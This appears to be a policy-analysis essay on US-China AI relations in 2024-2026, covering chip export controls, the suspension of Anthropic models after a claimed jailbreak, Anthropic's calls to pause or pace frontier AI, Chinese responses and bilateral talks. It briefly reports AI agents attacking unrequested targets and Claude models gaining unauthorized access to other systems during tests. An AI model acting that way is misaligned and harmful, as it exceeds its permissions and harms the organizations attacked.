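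An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models could do the same. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

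The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The directive was the least specific to China of all these controls. It applied equally to a bank in London and a laboratory in Beijing, and Anthropic already refused customers in China. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, mocked the government for wanting to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from "using our best models" (Fortune, 2026).

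Chinese commentators still saw the directive as part of an American effort to hold China back. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a *China Daily* opinion article, compared it to Cold War tactics and called it "naive and futile". Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a column in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, thought it would help China's open models, which American officials cannot switch off.

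These opinion articles don't state Chinese policy, but the directive did give its critics grounds for criticism, because it treated people differently by nationality even though a jailbroken model is also dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. Any safety rule that does this will look like a way of keeping an advantage, even if the fear behind it is real.

### Distillation, and keeping Chinese models out

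By 2026 Washington was also acting against Chinese models. Its main complaint was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. In July senior officials were reportedly considering sanctions.

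China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and a double standard. According to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading American ones.

Neither argument is strong. A developer can distill last year's American model and still release its own model on the same day as this year's. American companies that train on DeepSeek's outputs are mostly using models that their developers gave away for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. The ministry also said that the accusations had no legal basis. That claim is stronger, because it is unclear whether distillation breaks any law or only a company's terms of service.

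The Department of Homeland Security went further and banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. The order dates from late July, but the department made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It requires 102 agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any software built on them, because sensitive data might reach China. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek.

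In August, before the DeepSeek order was public, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University told Guancha.cn that Washington could exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban, because procurement rules, security advisories and the threat of legal liability would make them too risky for American companies to use. The order fits that forecast so far, though it binds only the government. China itself does not let ChatGPT serve the Chinese public.

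### How China describes the controls

Cai gives the fullest Chinese account of the policy as a whole, and thinks three administrations shared the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. Trump's first administration targeted particular companies, and Biden's controlled each step toward frontier AI, from chip design and manufacturing to memory. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

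Biden's officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Cai replies that the yard kept growing. The record from 2022 to January 2025 supports this, since each rule added goods, companies or countries and none loosened the controls much. Cai's account is less convincing on sales of the H200 chip to China. It explains such sales by calling Trump's second-term policy transactional, but an explanation that fits both tightening and loosening is hard to prove wrong.

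Official statements are blunter and vary little. When the United States listed Chinese technology companies as military-related in June 2026, China's foreign ministry called it groundless suppression, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop groundless suppression of Chinese firms* (2026). The commerce ministry said in October that the DeepSeek ban overstretched the concept of national security to "suppress Chinese enterprises". In the same statement, it denounced American sanctions on five Chinese entities over the "so-called" theft of trade secrets.

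Those sanctions concerned Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential AI documents while working there and later founded an AI company in Shanghai. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. The ministry objected in much the same words to these sanctions, which followed a criminal trial, and to a precautionary ban on software that perhaps no agency used. An official complaint of suppression is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes a particular measure.

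The requests in these statements can be more informative. In October, the ministry was angry about the controls but still wanted to talk. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry's statement also asked Washington to "make good use" of the two governments' AI dialogue, before warning that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests.

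### Are the controls narrow?

American officials have denied that they are trying to hold back China's economy. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the chip controls covered a narrow slice of technology, were based on security concerns and did not amount to a technology blockade. This argument has some merit, because the rules did not restrict most trade, including trade in ordinary chips, and militaries can use AI chips.

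The Cairo Review essay disputes the military reason for the controls, arguing that the companies behind China's best models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. But the armed forces could download DeepSeek's open-weight models without any link to the company. The essay is more persuasive about where the policy came from. Researchers first proposed controlling compute to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and according to the essay, the idea gradually narrowed to target China.

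Officials' statements about America's lead are harder to reconcile with a narrow purpose. Three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the lead over China in AI was "of utmost importance", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" ahead.

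If the country with the better AI will also have the better army, a government that cares only about defense will want a lead in AI. Washington's motive still matters to China, though. If Washington worried only about weapons, China might one day satisfy it by proving that the chips were in civilian data centers. That proof would not be enough if Washington wanted a lead, because China would also have to stay behind.

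That is close to what Chinese officials mean by containment. The evidence supports their view at least in part, because slowing Chinese AI was one purpose of the chip controls, as American officials said. The June directive supports it less well, because its stated cause was a security flaw and it ended within three weeks.

### Countermeasures and Pax Silica

China has answered with controls of its own. China put seven American companies on its "unreliable entity" list the day after Biden's diffusion rule came out. *China Daily* admitted the move did not match the American rule in scale or consequence, but said it showed resolve.

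Minerals gave China much more leverage. In December 2024, one day after that month's chip rule, China banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, to the United States. By May 2025 it had also restricted rare earths, and the Cairo Review essay predicted stoppages at electric carmakers. China suspended the December ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

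The State Department launched Pax Silica the following month. Its members, which include Japan and South Korea but not China, agreed to work together to secure the minerals, energy and chips that AI needs. Pax Silica organizes America's allies into a supply chain for AI that excludes China, which is what Cai means by a contest over whose technology the world will use. It does not ban sales to China, though, and its members have good reason to want other sources of minerals after the shortages of 2025. In Congress, supporters of the MATCH Act want allied countries to adopt America's limits on chipmaking equipment.

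Each government can now cite the other's export controls to justify its own. China's bans on mineral exports also weaken its claim to oppose such controls on principle, since it used them itself once it controlled supplies that other countries needed.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The controls made AI more expensive to develop in China but did not stop Chinese developers from coming close to the frontier. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its models trail by about seven months on average. With more chips, they might trail by less or not at all. Nobody has a good estimate of what would have happened without the controls, so the success of Chinese models is not enough to show that the controls failed, though both the Cairo Review essay and Cai take it as a sign that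 they did.

The effect on China's chip industry is easier to see. Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025, according to the Fudan analysis, while China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from over 20% to around 5%. China is less independent than the 41% suggests, because American rules had limited the supply of better chips to that market, and Huawei still produces only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

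Cai doubts that foreign pressure will automatically strengthen Chinese AI, and expects it to raise costs first, then prompt a push to replace foreign products, and perhaps much later lead to a real advance. If Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or settle for poor substitutes, the controls could make the gap permanent.

The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers toward open models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied language-model projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a project in order to change it. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week (about one extra fork every seven weeks) among projects associated with China and by 0.012 (about one every year and a half)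 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to chips.

Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted toward methods for shrinking models and running them with less computing power. A shortage of chips would produce both changes, but the study shows only that they coincided with the controls. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rule, and OpenAI has never served users in mainland China, which gave programmers there another reason to prefer models they could download. The Chinese government was also promoting open-source software well before 2022. The comparison with American projects adjusts for a worldwide surge of interest in AI, but not for causes specific to China.

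If the controls did encourage open models, they made a later safety agreement harder, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Cai thinks the US government most fears a contest built around open models that the whole world shares. People who worry about losing control of AI have their own reasons to fear such a contest, whichever country wins.

### Safety proposals made during a chip blockade

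In 2023, soon after China published its draft rules on generative AI, a Chinese contributor to an English-language forum on AI risk disagreed with foreigners who saw the rules as a sign that China might agree to a treaty. The writer asked them to imagine a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few little-known Americans sincerely wanted a treaty to limit AI, even though their government was then doing all it could to cripple China's AI. The writer did not think the friend would believe it.

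One of the people who replied, a Westerner who had done business in China, agreed that Chinese people often took Western ideals for hypocrisy, but had found senior officials, many of them trained as engineers, willing to consider a technical argument on its merits. The original writer endorsed this reply, so both accepted that officials might listen to a sound technical case even if they would not listen to an appeal to shared values.

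Another participant argued that China would not need to trust American motives. If its leaders saw powerful AI as a threat to stability, they should welcome a limit on American models and accept a limit on their own in exchange. The writer replied that China wanted to win and that stopping while behind meant losing. Someone then asked why, in that case, regulators were proposing rules that would hamper Chinese developers. Three months later the regulators softened those rules, which supports the writer's view.

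These were the impressions of a few individuals, and one commenter complained that the original post cited almost no evidence. The two governments' later actions give some support to both sides. In November 2024, with the chip controls in force and a new round weeks away, Xi and Biden affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 China agreed to resume official talks on AI. So the controls have not made every agreement impossible. But the 2023 argument was about a treaty that would require China to give up some AI capability, and neither of these steps did.

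The controls also complicate such a treaty because most plans for limiting AI training rely on tracking chips, which Washington has withheld to try to slow China. A Chinese official who reads a proposal to register every large data center will see the same focus on chips and may ask what the United States would do with the list. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks.

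Some Americans propose a slowdown and chip controls together. Castillo and Chan report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that in a September 2026 essay Dario Amodei called for both a global slowdown, which would need China's cooperation, and continued limits on the chips China can buy.

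## American companies' calls to slow AI in 2026, and the Chinese replies

Unlike an export control, a worldwide AI slowdown would need China's consent. The American company Anthropic argued for such a slowdown twice in 2026, in a report on 4 June and in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September. The US government backed neither proposal. A private company can't offer China a treaty, so the Chinese replies are only indirect evidence of how Beijing would treat one. But they do show how Chinese officials and commentators react when Americans say that AI itself is dangerous enough to slow down.

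### The June report

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic's policy institute, which Clark leads. They argued that AI was taking over the work of building AI and that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, though they did not think that had happened yet or was inevitable.

Much of their evidence came from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the authors warned that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests each new model on speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled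 person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

Favaro and Clark worried that once people were no longer involved in building AI models, small faults in one model might grow worse in the models it built, until nobody could control the result. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Many readers took this as a demand to stop immediately. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

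The authors thought nobody could yet meet the requirements for a useful pause. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes.

Verifying a slowdown was the hard part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the necessary equipment has many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly carried on could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as proof that states can verify limits on complex technology. But they said such arrangements took decades to build, and there would not be that much time for AI.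 Their institute would research verification. If a working system existed, they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause once other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by Anthropic alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less.

The report contained few requests of the US government beyond joining the discussion. The proposal did not name China either, but its phrase "multiple countries" almost certainly includes China.

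Even under identical conditions, a simultaneous stop would leave American companies ahead, and Chinese readers had some reason to think Anthropic wanted that. In May, Anthropic had published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the one it clearly preferred, Washington had tightened export controls further and disrupted Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Anthropic thought American safety talks with China were also most likely to succeed in that scenario. A reader of that paper could see the June report as the second half of a plan to get further ahead and then stop.

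### Doubts at Fudan University

The most detailed Chinese reply to the June report came 13 days later, from five researchers at the Fudan center that had also analyzed the H200 sales. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarizes the proposal mostly fairly, including its conditions. It also says Anthropic warned in the report that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, but the report gives no date. Clark had made a similar forecast separately in May, putting the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028.

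The Fudan researchers doubted that anyone could verify a pause. Companies can train models inside private data centers, outsiders have almost no way to detect a better algorithm, and no independent body exists to check. In May the Pentagon had also arranged for eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, where outsiders would see even less. Negotiators might also spend years agreeing on limits for models that nobody used any more, because AI companies now update their models every few weeks or months, while the missiles in the nuclear treaty changed slowly.

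Anthropic had already conceded much of this, which is why it wanted research on verification before any pause. The Fudan researchers go too far when they object that a pause could never cover thousands of startups, universities and open-source projects. Few of these can afford to train a frontier model, and Anthropic proposed a pause for laboratories at or near the frontier. Their point about classified networks is harder to answer. The Pentagon's agreements cover the use of models, not their training, but if China agreed to a pause, it would still have to believe that no American military project was continuing in secret, and American officials would have the same worry about China.

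The researchers also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June, three days before the report came out. A week earlier, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The figures that Favaro and Clark used to show how fast AI was advancing also showed investors how good Claude was. On 9 June, while still promoting the idea of a pause, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

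The timing fits more than one explanation. A company about to sell shares gains from a reputation for caution, though telling investors that it might stop improving its main product doesn't obviously help. But Anthropic would pause only under conditions that nobody could meet soon, so investors had little to fear. The release of the new models was consistent with the report, which had never promised that Anthropic would stop alone, but it can't have helped to persuade anyone.

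Even a purely commercial motive would differ from containment, because a company protecting its market would want to stop OpenAI as much as DeepSeek. But the two motives could lead to the same rules. The researchers cite David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suppress cheaper open-source models. Such regulations would hurt Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models, even if Anthropic had only its American rivals in mind.

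The researchers are most persuasive on Anthropic's ties to American security agencies. In 2025 the company introduced a version of Claude for national-security customers and won a contract with the Pentagon. It forbids using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers point out that these rules mainly protect people in the United States and do not rule out foreign intelligence work. They also cite a Financial Times report, published the day after Anthropic's own report, that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, presumed that China was among the targets. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder why they should take advice on restraint from a company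 that was helping to prepare attacks on their networks.

Still, Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration. In February 2026, after the company refused to remove its two rules from the Pentagon contract, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and the defense secretary labeled it a supply chain risk. The White House did not support the June report, and eight days after it appeared the Commerce Department restricted the company's two best models. Fudan University's researchers describe all of this, and joke that Trump and Lutnick may have read the call for a pause closely and acted on it. They say states could use a company's proposal against each other, but they don't claim that Anthropic was carrying out an American policy of containment.

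Many of the critics quoted in the Chinese replies are American. Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic of the industry's promises, thought the report had presented faster programming under human supervision as self-improvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier described Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing". So a Chinese reader could distrust the proposal without being especially suspicious of the United States.

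### The September essay

Three months later, Altman sided with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes Altman's response, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk's, "Dario is right". Neither response mentioned China or promised to delay a particular model. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, the essay followed a week of public warnings from AI researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

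Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown how a group of agents might attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a more capable group could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

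He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training and improving their models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The Fudan researchers had faulted him for not supporting a pause in 2023. He said that the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

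His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In the first, each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

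| Who would act | June report | September essay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, without waiting for others | Do research on verifying a pause | Admit outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| American AI companies | Slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so | Admit evaluators, share safety standards and limit the rate of progress |
| US government | Join talks about how a pause could work | Require evaluators at every frontier company, help companies coordinate, seek coordination with China and keep chip controls |
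| China | Not named, but its laboratories would stop under the same conditions as American ones | Coordinate with the United States on AI safety and pace, with verification |

The essay was much more explicit about rivalry with China than the June report was. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser quoted three of the essay's phrases, "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after hearing them. Shultz's article *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) also quotes Amodei as telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

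### The ministry and the *Global Times*

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), its spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He wanted all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

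Guo did not say whether China would slow down. In the remarks state media reported, he didn't name Amodei, mention chips or accuse anyone of containment. He may have used "fear-mongering" to mean warnings about AI or warnings about China. The second meaning fits better with "confrontation and vicious competition". It also wouldn't contradict Chinese regulators, who have been warning about loss of control since 2024.

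The ministry's spokesperson had reason to be vague, since Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington later that month and a spokesperson would not want to commit China to a position beforehand. The ministry was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic over a company report on alleged China-linked activity, which the ministry said contained smears. Its annoyance on 14 September may have been as much about Anthropic as about the proposal.

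The accusation of containment came from the *Global Times*, which published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) on the day of Guo's briefing. Chen took Guo's remark as a criticism of American rhetoric about China. Chen also treated the dangers of AI as real and listed recent examples, including four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. According to one subheading, even a "winner" could not escape the risks. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan, complained that Washington was so intent on containing China that it might push safety aside. He also warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages".

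Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, reported that several Chinese experts thought Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who refused to do so had the same aim of containing China. Qi's example of those who refused was Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who had said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said of those who wanted a slowdown that leaders who find their lead harder to keep "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

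Xin thought Americans were neglecting a real danger because they were preoccupied with China, and Amodei could agree with much of that. Ma and Li, by contrast, thought the danger was a pretext. One was a telecom analyst and the other a trade specialist, and neither was an expert on AI safety.

Qi's article also has a logical problem. If proposing to slow down and refusing to slow down are both containment, no American position could count as evidence against the theory. But the article does identify a goal that the two American camps shared. Johnson, Trump and Amodei all said they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and they disagreed about whether it could slow down and still do that.

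Analysts outside the Chinese press gave calmer explanations. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, who was sure China was not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. Su's explanation did not depend on a theory about American motives. Su thought Beijing regarded AI as essential to its sovereignty and would not risk its position after years of narrowing the gap.

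Gabriel Wagner, who studies Chinese AI policy at Concordia, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The third version of China's safety framework came out within days of Amodei's essay, and Wagner reported that it covered recursive self-improvement and cyberattacks by frontier models. Amodei had raised the same dangers, though Beijing publicly objected to the way he did so.

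### The accusation and the text of the essay

Qi was right that the essay protects the American lead. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The News International quotes him as wanting democracies' lead over autocracies to stay "as large as possible". According to Chen, Reuters understood him to mean that democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China.

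Qi was also right about the controls. Amodei urged Washington to tighten restrictions on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation. He evidently saw no contradiction between export controls and working with China on safety. When he summarized his plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the third step was to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

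The controls make the slowdown possible. With a lead of about seven months on average, American companies could not delay for a year on their own without falling behind, and Amodei wanted an extra year or two. To gain that much time and stay in front, he needed China to slow down as well, either because it agreed to or because it could not get enough chips. (This reasoning assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed without new American models to learn from. If they relied heavily on distillation, a slower America would also mean a slower China.)

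Some analysts who discussed the essay described export controls as a way to set the pace of China's AI development without its consent. If they are right, China has reason to call this part of the plan containment. Amodei wants to restrict chip sales to China because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he would presumably not recommend the same restrictions on the United States if China were ahead.

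The text gives much less support to the claim that safety was a pretext. Both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concerned the behavior and speed of American AI, not Chinese models. He wanted to put Anthropic under supervision first, then other companies in democratic countries. Someone who only wanted to hold China back would have asked for tighter chip controls and left American developers alone, as Johnson preferred. Amodei's proposal could instead reduce the American lead, and he told CBS that the possibility of China not slowing down was his "toughest dilemma".

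Later events also count against Ma's explanation. If American companies wanted a slowdown because it was getting harder to stay ahead, they should have lost interest when staying ahead became easier. The gap between the best American and Chinese models grew during the autumn on Artificial Analysis's harder tests, but Amodei repeated his call at the end of November, in more detail. This doesn't refute Ma's explanation, because Amodei may have been judging the lead by other measures, and a company in front can always want a larger margin.

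Anthropic's commitment in the essay to admit evaluators does not disprove Ma's prediction that nobody would really slow down. Evaluators can report on safety practices but do not by themselves delay a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), an American who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. He thought Amodei's writing was a reason to stop trusting him with so much power. Karpf and Li Yong both distrusted the company's interests, but Karpf accepted the case for regulation and wanted someone outside the industry to write the rules.

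Other Western readers thought Amodei had undermined his own offer. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted. It also asked why, if AI could escape human control, anyone should assume that the United States would control the AI that gave it this advantage. The letter in The Straits Times cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledged that the study was about ordinary citizens, not the leaders who would make the decision.

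The essay therefore contains an American safety proposal and a plan to keep China behind, which depend on each other. Chinese commentators who called all of it containment were wrong about why Amodei wanted to slow down, but they had a fair case about his offer to China, which was to cooperate on safety while staying behind the United States.

### From October to December

Some Americans took that objection seriously. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued on 6 October that China would never accept a deal on pacing that left it permanently in second place. He proposed that the United States threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that bound both countries. This might be a better deal for China than Amodei's, if Washington would drop the threat in return for Chinese restraint. It would also invite accusations of containment during the negotiations, because the threat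 would be to hold China back.

Amodei's November essay was mostly about American law. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at frontier companies. He also wanted speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some mechanism for pacing frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these rules voluntarily. Such rules would bind American companies whatever China did, so they are harder to describe as containment than a joint stop would be. Amodei also praised the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had set up with China in September.

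Amodei, however, sounded less open to a pause than Favaro and Clark had in June. They had wanted the world to be able to pause and expected Anthropic to join if others did. Amodei now called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official who had followed Anthropic's statements that year could fairly ask which one described the company's position. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026), a short news summary from 7 December, reported that he would support a pause if others could verify it and China took part. That is close to the June position, and it leaves the decision partly to Beijing.

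Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought Amodei had the steps in the wrong order. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an agreement with China was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate.

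Such a pause would be evidence of American intent, because a government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to give up months of its lead before China had promised anything. It would also answer Ma's complaint that Americans want others to slow down while they keep running, which neither of Anthropic's proposals fully did. The risk is that China would simply use the time to catch up. Lifland had a second plan for that case, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Chinese officials could read that plan too, and would have to decide whether the pause was an offer or the first stage of another attempt to hold them back.

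## Talks between the two governments, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Only the US and Chinese governments could agree to a slowdown, though Anthropic could propose one. The two governments discussed AI at five main meetings between May 2024 and November 2026, and announced no agreement to slow AI development at any of them. What they published after those meetings is better evidence of what China will accept than China's replies to an American company.

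### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both sides accepted that AI carries serious risks and needs some global governance. They issued no joint statement and planned no joint project.

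Each side also complained about the other in its public account of the talks. The White House said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, which by then included chip controls that had been in place for 19 months. So China raised the controls at the first official talks on AI risk, but didn't make lifting them a condition of attending. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

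Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. Neither gave up much, since the United States had already adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022 and no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. But China had not made such a commitment in public before. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons or the systems that warn a president of an incoming attack, where an AI's mistake could still lead a person to make a terrible decision.

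At the same meeting, Xi told Biden that the American policy of "small yard, high fence" was no way for a great power to behave. About two weeks later Washington tightened its chip controls and China retaliated with its ban on mineral exports, but China did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists agreements on aircraft, beef, soybeans and Iran, but nothing on AI. It includes a Chinese promise to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but no American promise about chips.

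China was more willing to publicize the AI talks. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. The announcement is some evidence that Beijing did not regard talks about AI risk as a trap. It also shows one way China benefited from the talks, by appearing as America's equal.

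China had other reasons to keep the relationship calm. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, agreeing to talk about AI was an easy way to keep relations calm. In a second analysis, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, CSIS counted AI among the important issues that the leaders had treated only lightly. Researchers at Fudan University were more hopeful, and thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

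Over the summer, former American officials argued that the planned talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to a South China Morning Post article, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may have reassured skeptics in Washington, but it was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators that summer said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway. China went ahead with the talks despite this suspicion, perhaps because it could attend them without giving anything up.

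### Washington, September 2026

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place as part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, in the same briefing as tariff cuts and a new trade council. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Because the same officials handled trade and AI risk, either side could have tried to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but the published results don't include any such exchange.

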